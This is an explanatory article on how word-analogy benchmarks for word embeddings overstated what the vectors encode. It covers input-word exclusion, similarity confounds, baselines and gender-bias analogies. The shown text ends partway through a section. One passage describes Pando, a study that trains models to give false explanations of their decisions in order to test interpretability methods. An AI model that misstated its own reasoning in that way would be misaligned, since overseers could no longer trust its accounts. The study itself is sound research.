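# What the failure of word-analogy tests teaches about validating interpretability claims

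## What was the word-analogy test, and what was it taken to show?

A word embedding assigns each word a vector, a list of numbers learned from the contexts in which the word occurs. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) described a fast way to learn these vectors and a test made of analogies, such as "man is to woman as king is to what?" Taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" appeared to give "queen". This became the best-known fact about word embeddings, and many people took it to show how a trained system stores meaning. Later work found the test a poor guide to this. Its history matters for interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to establish what trained models have learned and how they use it.

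### Words as vectors

Embeddings are based on an idea from 1950s linguistics that words occurring in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. The simplest version only requires counting how often words appear near each other. *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), gives counts from Wikipedia in which "cherry" appears near "pie" 442 times and near "computer" twice, while "digital" appears near "pie" 5 times and near "computer" 1,670 times. Each word's vector is its list of counts.

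The usual way to compare two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

Here v · w is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and |v| is the length of v. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Dividing by the lengths keeps frequent words, which have longer vectors, from looking similar to everything. When the vectors count only three neighbouring words ("pie", "data" and "computer"), "information" has a cosine of 0.996 with "digital" and 0.018 with "cherry".

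The embeddings of 2013 are shorter, typically 50 to 1,000 numbers per word, and a program learns them instead of counting. In one common version of the skip-gram method, part of a software package called word2vec, the program picks a word in running text, say "apricot" in "a tablespoon of apricot jam". It treats the neighbouring words as positive examples and a few random words as negative ones. It then models the probability that a word c is a real neighbour of w as

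1 / (1 + e^(−c · w))

and nudges the vectors so that this number rises for "jam" and falls for the random words. Nobody needs the resulting classifier. The vectors are the product, and words that keep similar company end up with similar ones. No single coordinate has a clear meaning. Nor does anything in the procedure mention capital cities, genders or verb tenses, so finding those relations in the result was a surprise.

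### How the test works

An analogy such as man : woman :: king : queen has the form a : a\* :: b : b\*, where a, a\* and b are the input words and b\* is the target. The offset is the difference between the vectors of two related words, a\* − a. If an embedding stored the male-to-female relation as one fixed offset, adding that offset to the vector for "king" should give a vector close to the one for "queen". The psychologists Rumelhart and Abrahamsonproposed in 1973, long before word2vec, that people solve such problems by completing a parallelogram, with "apple", "tree" and "grape" as three corners and "vine" as the fourth.

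Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, writes the test as a formula:

x\* = argmax over x of cos(x, a\* − a + b)

The test searches the vocabulary for the word x whose vector has the highest cosine with the landing point a\* − a + b. The embedding scores a point if that word is exactly b\*. The search skips a, a\* and b, so none of the three input words can be the answer. This rule, called input-word exclusion, turned out to matter a great deal, but it is easy to miss because Mikolov and colleagues gave it only in a parenthesis.

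An invented vocabulary of five words in three dimensions is enough to follow the arithmetic:

| Word (invented vectors) | Vector |
|---|---|
| man | (1, 4, 0) |
| woman | (1, 4, 1) |
| king | (4, 1, 0) |
| queen | (4, 1, 3) |
| castle | (4, −2, 2) |

The offset from "man" to "woman" is (1, 4, 1) − (1, 4, 0) = (0, 0, 1). Adding it to "king" gives (4, 1, 1). No word in the table has that vector. An exact match is also unlikely in a real embedding with hundreds of dimensions, so the test uses the nearest word.

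### The benchmark and the first scores

Before 2013, researchers usually compared embeddings by printing a few example words with their nearest neighbours and leaving readers to judge whether the lists looked sensible. Mikolov and colleagues wanted a harder, more objective test. They listed word pairs by hand for 14 relations, then combined pairs from the same list to make questions. A list of 68 large American cities with their states yielded about 2,500 questions. The full collection, known as the Google analogy set, has 19,544 questions: 8,869 that its makers called semantic, such as capitals and currencies, and 10,675 syntactic ones, such as plurals and past tenses. Mikolov and colleagues credited the king and queen result to an earlier paper by Mikolov, Wen-tau Yih and Geoffrey Zweig.

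The number of questions varies widely between relations. By Linzen's count, 4,524 questions concern the full list of world capitals, and only 506 concern gender, the relation in the famous example. Slightly over half of the questions deal with places and their capitals, states, currencies or nationality words, so the overall score largely reflects performance on geography.

The marking was strict. A synonym of the right answer counted as a mistake, and since the vocabulary could run to a million words, a blind guess had practically no chance. Against that background the reported figures looked impressive:

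| Embedding | Numbers per word | Training words | Semantic (%) | Syntactic (%) | Total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collobert and Weston | 50 | 660 million | 9.3 | 12.3 | 11.0 |
| Huang | 50 | 990 million | 13.3 | 11.6 | 12.3 |
| Mikolov, recurrent network | 640 | 320 million | 8.6 | 36.5 | 24.6 |
| Skip-gram | 300 | 783 million | 50.0 | 55.9 | 53.3 |
| CBOW | 1,000 | 6 billion | 57.3 | 68.9 | 63.7 |
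| Skip-gram | 1,000 | 6 billion | 66.1 | 65.1 | 65.6 |

CBOW (continuous bag-of-words) predicts a word from its neighbours, while skip-gram predicts the neighbours from the word. The table's rows differ in vector size and amount of training text, so the table on its own can't show which method is better. Mikolov and colleagues also compared the methods using the same 320 million words of training text and 640 numbers per word for each. Skip-gram scored 55% on the semantic questions, compared with 24% for CBOW and 9% for the recurrent network. CBOW led on the syntactic questions, with 64% to skip-gram's 59%.

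They also printed some individual answers, and the wrong ones were on the right topic but didn't fit the relation. The offset from "France" to "Paris" took "Italy" to "Rome" and "Japan" to "Tokyo". The offset from "copper" to its symbol "Cu" took "gold" to "Au" but "uranium" to "plutonium". The offset from "Microsoft" to its chief executive, "Ballmer", took "Google" to "Yahoo".

*Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013), a second paper from the same year, described a faster way to train skip-gram vectors. Trained on a billion words of news, the vectors scored around 60% on the Google set. The paper also introduced 3,218 analogies between phrases, such as Montreal : Montreal Canadiens :: Toronto : Toronto Maple Leafs. The best model, trained on about 33 billion words, reached 72% on these.

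Other groups took up the test quickly. By 2017, published scores on the Google set ranged from about 40% to 75%, and the set had become one of the most popular benchmarks for embeddings (Rogers, Drozd and Li, 2017, *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*). Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025) suggest in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* that analogy made an appealing demonstration because people regard it as central to human thought.

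### Two claims on one score

People used the score to support two different claims. One was that a given embedding is better than another. Mikolov and colleagues used the test this way to choose between architectures, vector sizes and amounts of data, and they said they expected the score to correlate with usefulness in applications. Such a ranking can be checked by putting both embeddings into a translation or search system and seeing which system works better. Jurafsky and Martin consider this kind of trial the most important way to evaluate an embedding. If the results match the analogy test's ranking, the test has passed the check, even if nobody knows why it works.

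The 2013 paper also tested its vectors on one task other than analogies, with mixed results. The task was to choose which of five words filled the gap in each of 1,040 sentences. Skip-gram vectors alone got 48.0% right, slightly below an older method based on word counts (49%) and well below recurrent networks (55.4%), though combining skip-gram with recurrent networks set a new record of 58.9%. Because this was only one task, and the vectors were trained on much less text than those that topped the analogy table, the result doesn't refute the ranking claim. But it is some reason not to assume that vectors with higher analogy scores are more useful.

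The other claim is about what is inside the embedding. On this view a relation such as capital-of corresponds to one direction and distance, the same for every pair:

a\* − a ≈ b\* − b

In their second paper, Mikolov and colleagues described many linguistic patterns as "linear translations", meaning shifts by a fixed vector, and illustrated this with a two-dimensional plot of countries and capitals. They acknowledged that skip-gram might produce linear structure because the model itself is nearly linear. But they noted that vectors from recurrent networks, which are highly non-linear, also improve on the test as training data grows, and they took this as a sign that non-linear models favour linear structure too. That inference holds only if a rising score on the test is evidence of linear structure.

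This second claim is an interpretability claim because it describes how a trained model holds information. If true, it would let people read or edit relations in the vectors. Rogers and colleagues similarly distinguish the benchmark's assumption that known pairs are enough to recover other words in the same relation from its assumption that the score reflects how far an embedding encodes such relations. However, the formula finds the word nearest to the landing point without ever comparing a\* − a with b\* − b. Matching offsets would produce a high score, but other causes may too, and ruling them out takes separate evidence.

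Researchers who study large language models, the networks behind today's chatbots, still use this idea, which they call the linear representation hypothesis. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe it as the claim that a direction in the model's internal space can represent a concept. Under this hypothesis, projecting the model's internal state onto that direction measures roughly how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction changes the model's behaviour accordingly. They find good support for the weak version, that some concepts are represented this way, and substantial evidence against extending it to all concepts.

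### The methods that came later

A language model turns input into output through many layers, each of which computes a set of numbers called its activations. Most interpretability methods start from these numbers.

A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to predict a property from a model's activations. For example, to test whether a layer encodes parts of speech, a researcher runs sentences through the model, records the layer's activations for each word, and trains the probe to tell nouns from verbs. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on words held out of training. High accuracy shows that the information can be decoded from the activations, but not whether the model uses it.

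Feature attribution scores how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. If a model labels a film review negative, an attribution method might give "dreadful" a high score and "the" a score near zero. One family of methods measures how much a tiny change to each part of the input would shift the output. The scores indicate which parts matter, but give little information about what happens to them inside the model.

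A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

where h is the vector of activations, the d's are the dictionary's directions, and nearly all of the z's are zero for any one input. Each dictionary entry is called a latent. Researchers turned to SAEs because single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, and they hoped that latents would be cleaner. To interpret a latent, a person or another language model usually looks at the inputs that activate it most and writes a short description.

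In an intervention, an experimenter changes a model's internal activations and observes the effect on its output. The experimenter may set some activations to zero, replace them with activations from a run on a different input, or add a chosen direction to them. Adding woman − man to "king" is similar, but a table of word vectors has no output, so the experimenter can only check which words are near the result.

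A null model is a system built to lack the claimed structure, such as the same network with random weights. Researchers run the same analysis on it, and if it scores about as well as the real model, the score is no evidence for the structure. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. An arithmetic exam made up of long word problems has weak construct validity, because slow readers can fail it even if they know the arithmetic.

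### Why there is seldom an answer key

Everyone agrees that "queen" is the correct answer to the analogy test, but this only lets researchers check the output. They have no agreed answer for how an embedding represents the relation between "king" and "queen", because that representation came from training and nobody designed it. The same is true of large models. As Barez and colleagues put it, people specify how a network learns and not what it learns. A researcher who claims that a latent stands for deception, or that a layer computes grammatical number, therefore has no design to check the claim against.

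Barez and colleagues write that researchers often validate interpretability methods by whether the results seem intuitively right, and they count evaluation among the field's most pressing open problems. "King − man + woman = queen" was a highly plausible result by that standard. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, also finds no accepted metrics for whether an explanation is faithful or complete, and says it is difficult to tell a real mechanism from a story that people have imposed on the model.

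One way around the problem is to build models whose inner rule is known in advance. *Pando* (2026) trains models to follow a known decision tree, a fixed series of yes-or-no questions. Some of the models learn to explain their decisions truthfully, some learn to give false explanations and some learn to give none. *Pando* then scores interpretability methods only by how much they improve predictions of a model's behaviour on new cases, compared with querying the model from outside. However, a rule that researchers train into a model on purpose may be represented more neatly than anything the model would learn in ordinary training, so a method that finds the deliberate rule could still miss the ordinary kind.

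## What happens when the input words are allowed as answers?

The unrestricted test, which some papers call "vanilla" or "honest", drops input-word exclusion, so a, a\* and b can all be answers. On most questions it returns an input word, usually b. For example, it completes "man is to woman as king is to" with "king".

### Why the exclusion looked harmless

The rule had sensible reasons behind it. Every question in the Google set has four different words, so the exclusion never removes a right answer there. It also removes only three candidates from a very large vocabulary. Linzen adds in a footnote that anyone with a reasonable grasp of the task would probably rule out a, a\* and b.

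A person leaves out "king" because they understand the question. A table of word vectors can't understand it, so a programmer has to add a rule to the search that excludes the input words. In the footnote, Linzen adds that such a rule probably improves the score, but it also weakens the score as evidence about how the embedding arranges its words.

The original word2vec code applies the rule, as does gensim, a popular software library. Schluter (2018), in *The word analogy testing caveat*, reports finding it in every test suite examined. But Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, suspected that few people in the field knew about it, and they say the response to a first version of their paper confirmed this.

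The invented five-word vocabulary used earlier to explain the arithmetic is enough to see the effect. There the landing point for king − man + woman was (4, 1, 1), and its cosines with the five words are:

| Word (invented vectors) | Cosine with the landing point |
|---|---|
| king | 0.972 |
| queen | 0.925 |
| castle | 0.770 |
| woman | 0.500 |
| man | 0.457 |

"King" comes first, and "queen" wins only once the rule has barred "king".

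### How far the scores fall

Linzen ran both versions of the test on skip-gram vectors trained on Wikipedia and a large collection of web pages. With the exclusion, the vectors scored about 60% on the Google set. Without it, the nearest word was b in 93% of cases and a\* in 5%, and it was never a. That left 2% of the questions for every other word in the vocabulary, including all the right answers. (Linzen also tried baselines that ignore the offset, and these recovered part of the normal score.)

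Other embeddings fell less steeply. Schluter tested GloVe, a method that fits word vectors to counts of how often words occur together, and Nissim and colleagues tested the word2vec vectors that Google had trained on news articles. Their scores on the Google set were:

| Embedding | Numbers per word | With exclusion (%) | Unrestricted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe (Schluter) | 50 | 46.2 | 30.4 |
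| GloVe (Schluter) | 100 | 63.2 | 33.5 |
| GloVe (Schluter) | 300 | 71.9 | 19.4 |
| word2vec (Nissim and colleagues) | 300 | 74 | 21 |

The analogy test is also used to rank embeddings. In the GloVe rows, the 300-number vectors score highest of the three sizes when the input words are excluded as answers and lowest when they are allowed. A researcher who chose a vector size by analogy score would therefore be relying partly on the exclusion rule.

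The 21% in the table also depends on the formula as well as the vectors. Nissim and colleagues tried a variant that multiplies and divides cosines where the standard formula in effect adds and subtracts them. On the same vectors and questions, it scored 75% with the exclusion and 47% without it.

The Google set leans towards easy relations, so later studies often used the Bigger Analogy Test Set, or BATS. It has 50 word pairs for each of 40 relations, split evenly among four types: inflections (student : students), derivations (bake : baker), encyclopedic facts (Athens : Greece) and lexicographic relations such as synonyms (sofa : couch). When Rogers and colleagues ran the unrestricted test on BATS with GloVe vectors, b was again the most common answer. In the derivational and encyclopedic relations, a\* was also returned in under 30% of cases, and the right answer was returned as rarely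 as a was.

Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, report both scores on BATS for six embeddings. Each cell in the table below gives the percentage score with the input words excluded, then the percentage score with them allowed. Dict2vec and Numberbatch draw on dictionaries or other knowledge sources as well as running text. The last two rows use the fixed vectors that two early language models, BERT and GPT-2, assign to each word or word fragment before taking context into account.

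| Embedding | Inflections | Derivations | Encyclopedic | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.6 / 9.9 | 15.8 / 0.5 | 19.8 / 20.3 | 6.3 / 0.6 |
| GloVe | 64.5 / 22.4 | 16.7 / 2.2 | 28.1 / 12.2 | 8.0 / 0.8 |
| dict2vec | 50.3 / 0.1 | 12.7 / 0.0 | 16.2 / 5.0 | 3.0 / 0.6 |
| Numberbatch | 36.0 / 22.6 | 6.0 / 2.9 | 5.6 / 6.6 | 0.4 / 0.6 |
| BERT | 56.8 / 1.8 | 28.8 / 22.9 | 4.1 / 7.3 | 0.2 / 1.5 |
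| GPT-2 | 11.9 / 1.9 | 35.9 / 24.8 | 1.4 / 5.0 | 0.3 / 1.1 |

Accuracy falls most on inflections, the type of analogy on which most embeddings looked strongest. Dict2vec's score on them drops from half correct to one in a thousand.

The same thing happens with whole sentences. Zhu and de Melo (2020), in *Sentence Analogies*, built analogies from sentence pairs such as "I've never been to Amman" and "I've never been to Jordan". They tested a range of methods for turning a sentence into a single vector, and all of them scored lower when the input sentences were allowed as answers. Averaging the GloVe vectors of a sentence's words scored 82% with the input sentences excluded and 41% with them allowed. One version of BERT fell from 65% to 15%.

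### Why the search returns b

If all the vectors have length one, ranking words by their cosine with the landing point is the same as ranking them by

cos(x, b) + cos(x, a\*) − cos(x, a)

where x is the candidate word. When x is b itself, the first term is 1, the highest value a cosine can take. Every other word starts behind, and the last two terms, which carry the effect of the offset, have to make up the difference. In the toy vocabulary "king" starts with 1 and "queen" with 0.809. The offset then adds 0.128 to the score for "queen" and takes 0.013 from the score for "king", so "king" still wins by 0.987 to 0.937.

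Researchers disagree about why real offsets fail to move the search from b to the right answer. Rogers and colleagues suggest that the offsets are small. Two forms of a word, such as a singular and its plural, can have such similar vectors that adding their difference to b barely changes it, so the search returns b. When the GloVe test on the Google set returned an input word, that word was b in 99% of cases, which Schluter also took to mean that a and a\* often cancel out.

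Fournier and colleagues reject this explanation and argue instead that the offsets point in directions that are too different. In their data, offsets within a relation have similar lengths, so if the step from b to b\* is long enough to reach the second word, the step from a to a\* should be too. They also estimated that offsets in the Google News vectors are about as long as the word vectors themselves.

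Their argument comes with a rule for when b beats b\*. Write o₁ for the offset a\* − a and o₂ for the offset b\* − b. With vectors of length one, subtracting the score of b from the score of b\* gives

(b + o₁) · b\* − (b + o₁) · b = o₁ · o₂ − (1 − cos(b, b\*))

so b wins whenever

o₁ · o₂ < 1 − cos(b, b\*)

The left side is the dot product of the two offsets, a measure of similarity that gives longer offsets more weight. The right side is the cosine distance between b and b\*. In the toy vocabulary, with every vector scaled to length one, the left side is 0.141 and the right side is 0.191, so the answer is "king". The rule is approximate for vectors of unequal length, but Fournier and colleagues found that b and b\* usually have similar lengths, so the approximation is good.

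The rule also provides a way to weigh the two explanations. For vectors of length one, the right side equals half the squared length of o₂. If o₁ and o₂ are equally long, b\* can beat b only when the cosine between the offsets is above 0.5 (an angle of less than 60 degrees). This holds however short the offsets are, because a short step from "student" to "students" only has to match a short step from "wife" to "wives". Small offsets are a problem only when the first pair's offset is much shorter than the second pair's. The toy vocabulary was built that way. Its offset from "man" to "woman" points in exactly the same direction as the one from "king" to "queen" but is a third as long. Doubling the first offset would have been enough to return "queen".

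In real embeddings the angle looks like the larger problem. In the Google News vectors, the average cosine between two offsets from the same relation is about 0.30 for inflections, 0.20 for encyclopedic relations, 0.16 for derivations and 0.03 for lexicographic relations. Even a cosine of 0.30 is an angle of about 73 degrees. Some individual pairs line up well enough to pass, which is why accuracy on inflections is still 9.9% in the unrestricted test. Zhu and de Melo conjecture that, for sentences, cos(x, a\*) − cos(x, a) tends to be small for most candidates, so the ranking mostly depends on similarity to b. This fits either account, since the difference can be small because the offset is short or because it points away from the candidates.

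Fournier and colleagues argue that a long step in the wrong direction leads back to b, and not to some unrelated word, because it leads away from every word in the vocabulary. The landing point has no words close by, and b is merely the least distant. An offset that takes "king" to such a point is poor evidence that the embedding stores a man-to-woman step that works for any word.

LRCos, a method that Rogers and colleagues compared with the offset formula, doesn't need the exclusion. It first trains a classifier on examples of the target class, such as "sister", "wife" and "woman", then looks for a word close to "king" that the classifier places in that class. The classifier doesn't place "king" there, so no rule has to exclude it. On BATS, LRCos scored much higher than the offset formula and did equally well with and without the exclusion. It has an advantage, though, because it learns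 from many word pairs and the offset formula gets only one.

### When the rule bars the right answer

In some relations the exclusion causes the opposite mistake. In snow : white :: sugar : white, the right answer is also the second input word, so the normal test marks the question wrong whatever the vectors are like. Rogers and colleagues came across this problem because accuracy on BATS generally rose as a\* and b\* became more similar, but dropped when their cosine was 0.9 or more. That band includes the questions in which a\* and b\* are the same word. They list four affected relations: countries and their languages, things and their colours, animals and their young, and animals and their shelters.

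Nissim and colleagues give more examples: "cat" and "dog" are both kinds of "animal", the past tense of "split" is "split", and the capital of Singapore is Singapore. Zhu and de Melo left out the unrestricted test for one relation, entailment (one sentence following from another), because every sentence entails itself.

In seven of the 24 BATS cells, the unrestricted score is higher than the normal one, probably because the normal test excludes some correct answers. All seven cells are in the encyclopedic and lexicographic columns, where several pairs can share an answer, so the correct answer can be one of the input words. Allowing more candidate words can't improve the result on a question whose answer was already allowed. If the two runs differed only in the exclusion rule, the gains must come from questions whose answer was an input word.

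But those gains don't show that the offsets work. A method that tends to return input words will get some questions right because an input word is the answer. Word2vec's 20.3% on encyclopedic relations may partly reflect this, so the unrestricted score doesn't reliably measure whether the offsets capture the relation either. Restricting the set of possible answers remains common, for example in intervention experiments that compare only two outputs of a language model.

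### "Man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker"

The exclusion rule also affected a well-known claim about prejudice in AI. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, reported that the Google News vectors completed the title's analogy with "homemaker" and "father is to doctor as mother is to" with "nurse". They argued that a search engine built on such vectors might rank John's web page above Mary's in a search for computer science students, even if the pages were otherwise identical.

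Bolukbasi and colleagues backed up the examples with a larger experiment. They looked for pairs of words whose difference pointed in nearly the same direction as the difference between "she" and "he", instead of completing an analogy from three words. The two words also had to be fairly close together. Ten crowd workers in the United States rated each of the top 150 pairs. For 72 pairs, such as queen–king, at least half of the workers judged the analogy appropriate, and for 29, such as nurse–surgeon, at least half judged that it reflected a stereotype. After the researchers removed the gender direction from words that should be neutral, the share of stereotyped pairs fell from 19% to 6%.

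The title analogy didn't come from this experiment. As Nissim and colleagues point out, it came from the standard offset formula, with the input words excluded. They ran that formula again on the Google News vectors, with and without the exclusion:

| Question | With exclusion | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|
| man : doctor :: woman : ? | gynecologist | doctor |
| he : doctor :: she : ? | nurse | doctor |
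| man : computer programmer :: woman : ? | homemaker | computer programmer |

Most people would say that the unprejudiced answer to the first question is "doctor", since English has no separate word for a female doctor. The usual code can't return that answer, so Nissim and colleagues argue that it is unfair to call the embedding biased for failing to give it. Bolukbasi and colleagues had disclosed the problem, but only in an appendix, where they say that the closest word is often the input word and that the definition excludes it. Their method of finding pairs also can't pair a word with itself, because such a pair has no direction and scores zero. They report that removing the gender direction changed the answer for "she" from "nurse" to "physician", but "doctor" was still impossible.

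The unrestricted test returns an input word for most questions, even those where gender plainly should change the answer, as with "king" and "queen". Its answer of "doctor" is therefore weak evidence that the embedding is fair, just as "nurse", the answer when input words are excluded, is weak evidence that it is prejudiced. With input words excluded, the answer also depends on how the question is worded, since "man" and "woman" lead to "gynecologist", while "he" and "she" lead to "nurse".

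Nissim and colleagues also object to how researchers choose which questions to ask and which answers to report. Their main example is a 2019 paper by Manzini and colleagues on racial and religious stereotypes. Some of its analogies appeared in the president's opening speech at that year's conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics. In the first version, Manzini and colleagues had accidentally swapped the two racial groups in their queries, and they still found stereotypes to report. In a later version they reported the analogy Christian : familial :: Muslim : warzone. Nissim and colleagues checked the same vectors and found that "warzone" ranked 7,172nd on average, while the top answer was "familial", an input word. But for Jew : journalist :: Muslim : ?, "terrorist" had an average position of 1.6 and ranked ahead of "journalist", even with the input words allowed.

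Nissim and colleagues say that word embeddings do contain human biases, and they cite several studies that found them by other means. Bolukbasi and colleagues had some evidence of this kind themselves. They measured where each occupation fell along the line between "she" and "he", and these positions had a rank correlation of 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation was. The occupations' positions in the Google News vectors also had a rank correlation of 0.81 with their positions in GloVe vectors trained on web pages. Measuring these positions involves no search for a nearest word, so the exclusion rule can't have produced these correlations.

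## How much of the score came from similar words and easy relations?

Once the exclusion rule bars b, the search often returns the word closest to b, which is the right answer to many questions. The vector for "bananas" lies close to that for "banana", so a search that starts at "banana" and moves a little way in almost any direction can still return the plural. This is a similarity confound, because the score is high when the right answer was already close to the input, regardless of the offsets. The choice of relations also raised the scores, because the Google set consists largely of relations on which the formula does well.

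### Finding the answer without the offset

Linzen measured the confound with baselines, simple methods that attempt the same questions with the offset missing or wrong. Three of them, all with the input words barred as answers, are:

- nearest neighbour of b: x\* = argmax over x of cos(x, b)
- ignoring a: x\* = argmax over x of cos(x, a\* + b)
- adding the offset backwards: x\* = argmax over x of cos(x, b − (a\* − a))

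The nearest-neighbour baseline doesn't use the example pair, so it gives the same answer whether the question asks for a plural or a synonym, except where the barred words differ. Ignoring a means looking for a word similar to both a\* and b. For Athens : Greece :: Baghdad : ?, "Iraq" resembles "Greece" because both are countries, and "Baghdad" because texts mention them together, so this baseline can find "Iraq" without any capital-of offset. Subtracting the offset instead of adding it moves the search in the wrong direction, which should ruin the result if correct answers depend on the offset.

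In the invented five-word vocabulary, it ruins nothing. With "king" barred, "queen" comes first whatever the method adds to "king", and "castle" is its closest rival among the permitted answers:

| Added to "king" (invented vectors) | Landing point | Cosine with "queen" | Cosine with "castle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right offset, (0, 0, 1) | (4, 1, 1) | 0.925 | 0.770 |
| Nothing | (4, 1, 0) | 0.809 | 0.693 |
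| "Woman" itself, (1, 4, 1) | (5, 5, 1) | 0.769 | 0.343 |
| An unrelated offset, (0, 1, 0) | (4, 2, 0) | 0.789 | 0.548 |
| The offset backwards, (0, 0, −1) | (4, 1, −1) | 0.647 | 0.577 |

The baselines fail far more often in a real embedding, because it has many thousands of candidate words, but they did very well on plurals. Linzen used skip-gram vectors trained with a context window of five words on each side. The nearest neighbour of b was the correct plural 70% of the time, and subtracting the offset instead of adding it still gave the correct plural 45% of the time. Rogers and colleagues reported that the offset formula beat the nearest neighbour by only 10 points on these questions. The plural questions may therefore test whether plurals lie close to their singulars rather than whether one offset leads from singular to plural.

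On other relations, such as adjectives and their superlatives, the baselines did poorly. The full formula also beat every baseline on every relation, so similarity can't account for the whole score. How much it accounts for depends on the embedding. Linzen compared three that differed only in their context window:

| Window (words on each side) | Normal test (%) | Lead over nearest neighbour of b (points) | Lead over ignoring a (points) |
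|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53 | 42 | 41 |
| 5 | 60 | 36 | 29 |
| 10 | 58 | 33 | 26 |

For the five-word window, subtracting the lead from the score leaves 24% for the nearest neighbour. This means two-fifths of the normal score requires no example pair. The embedding with the two-word window has the largest lead over both baselines, so someone looking for consistent offsets should prefer it, even though it has the lowest score on the benchmark.

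Linzen also reversed the questions, so that debug : debugging :: scream : screaming became debugging : debug :: screaming : scream. Reversing a question changes only the sign of the offset, so a test of offset consistency alone should give the same score both ways. But accuracy fell on most relations, by 11 points on average. For American cities and their states, it fell from 69% to 17%.

Part of that fall occurs because many cities share a state. The offsets from Sacramento to California and from Chicago to Illinois are therefore unlikely to match exactly, and a reversed question has several reasonable answers, of which the test accepts only one. But accuracy also fell from 90% to 53% on common capitals, where each country has one capital. The change in the nearest-neighbour baseline's accuracy is a better guide, since it had a correlation of 0.72 with the change in the formula's accuracy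 across the relations. Reversing a question changes which word is b, and so changes how likely the answer is to be b's nearest neighbour. Fourteen relations are a small sample, but the result is hard to explain if the test measures only offsets.

Linzen asked later researchers to report the nearest-neighbour baseline beside the normal score. In *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025) reported both for 13 embeddings on BATS. Each cell below gives the baseline's percentage, then the offset formula's. Ada-002 is an embedding model from OpenAI, and LLaMA 3 is a language model from Meta.

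| Embedding | Inflections | Derivations | Encyclopedic | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 39.4 / 77.5 | 19.6 / 31.9 | 6.8 / 13.7 | 6.6 / 6.2 |
| GloVe | 32.4 / 72.0 | 12.4 / 35.1 | 13.2 / 26.2 | 6.2 / 6.0 |
| ada-002 | 27.6 / 76.1 | 13.4 / 67.7 | 3.8 / 11.5 | 9.0 / 9.7 |
| LLaMA 3 | 10.0 / 7.9 | 11.2 / 9.9 | 1.8 / 1.1 | 1.6 / 0.9 |

For word2vec and GloVe, the offset roughly doubles the baseline score on inflections but adds nothing on lexicographic relations, such as synonyms and antonyms. For LLaMA 3, the formula scores below the baseline on all four types of relation. Mahajan and colleagues fed LLaMA 3 single words without context and used its final-layer activations as word vectors, so these results don't show that it is bad at analogies. But its score of 9.9% on derivations would, read alone, suggest a little offset structure, while comparison with the baseline suggests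 none.

### How the score divides

Fournier and colleagues show algebraically why similarity matters so much. Write o₁ for the offset a\* − a and o₂ for the offset b\* − b, as before. The score of the right answer is the cosine between b\* and the landing point b + o₁. Leaving aside the division by the two vectors' lengths, this is

(b + o₁) · b\* = b · b\* + o₁ · b\*

Since b\* is the same as b + o₂, the last term splits again:

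(b + o₁) · b\* = b · b\* + o₁ · o₂ + o₁ · b

The term b · b\* reflects how similar the two words of the second pair are. The term o₁ · o₂ reflects how similar the two offsets are, which is what the test is supposed to measure. The term o₁ · b doesn't involve b\*, so it is the same for every candidate.

For "queen" in the invented vocabulary, the three terms are 17, 3 and 0. They add up to 20, and dividing by the lengths gives the cosine of 0.925. For "castle", the terms are 14, 2 and 0, which add up to 16. Before the division, the total for "queen" is 4 higher, of which 3 comes from its similarity to "king" and 1 from the offset.

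Fournier and colleagues averaged each term over the questions in each BATS relation, using the Google News vectors. Pair similarity was large throughout, while offset similarity was always positive but almost always smaller. That fits the baselines' success, but a term's size doesn't determine how much it affects the answer, because only differences between candidates affect their ranking. If ten words are about equally close to b, pair similarity adds a large but similar amount to every score, and the small offset term still determines which word ranks first. The baselines are more direct evidence because they remove the offset and count how many answers are still correct.

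Another way to separate the terms is to score the offset's direction alone. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, tried the formula

x\* = argmax over x of cos(x − b, a\* − a)

which looks for the word whose offset from b points most nearly the same way as the example offset, however far from b the word is. On the Google set, accuracy dropped from 62.7% with the usual formula to 14.5%. On another set of grammatical analogies it dropped from 54.0% to 9.3%.

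Levy and Goldberg explain that the direction from "man" to "woman" leads from "king" to feminine words in general, and that the direction-only formula does not favour royal ones. The usual formula stays near "king" because of the pair-similarity term. On a third task, which only required ranking word pairs supplied in advance, the direction-only formula scored 44.8% and the usual one 38.5%. The supplied words were already related, so there was less need for similarity to narrow the choices. Direction carries some information about the relation, but too little to pick one word out of a vocabulary of nearly 190,000.

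Similarity can also defeat the right answer. In one of Levy and Goldberg's examples, London : England :: Baghdad : ?, the usual formula returns "Mosul", another Iraqi city. With vectors of length one, the formula adds a candidate's cosines with "England" and "Baghdad" and subtracts its cosine with "London":

| Candidate | Cosine with "England" | Cosine with "London" | Cosine with "Baghdad" |
|---|---|---|---|
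| Mosul | 0.130 | 0.141 | 0.755 |
| Iraq | 0.153 | 0.130 | 0.631 |

The difference between the "England" and "London" columns measures the relation, and "Iraq" leads on it by 0.034. But "Mosul" wins because it leads by 0.124 on similarity to "Baghdad". Verb errors follow the same pattern. Levy and Goldberg found that a wrong answer was over ten times more likely to be the right verb in the wrong inflection than the wrong verb in the right inflection. When the search failed, it usually stayed close to b and missed the relation.

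### Accuracy by similarity

If similarity matters this much, accuracy should rise steadily with the cosine between b and b\*. Rogers and colleagues sorted the BATS questions into bands by that cosine and scored each band with the input words barred:

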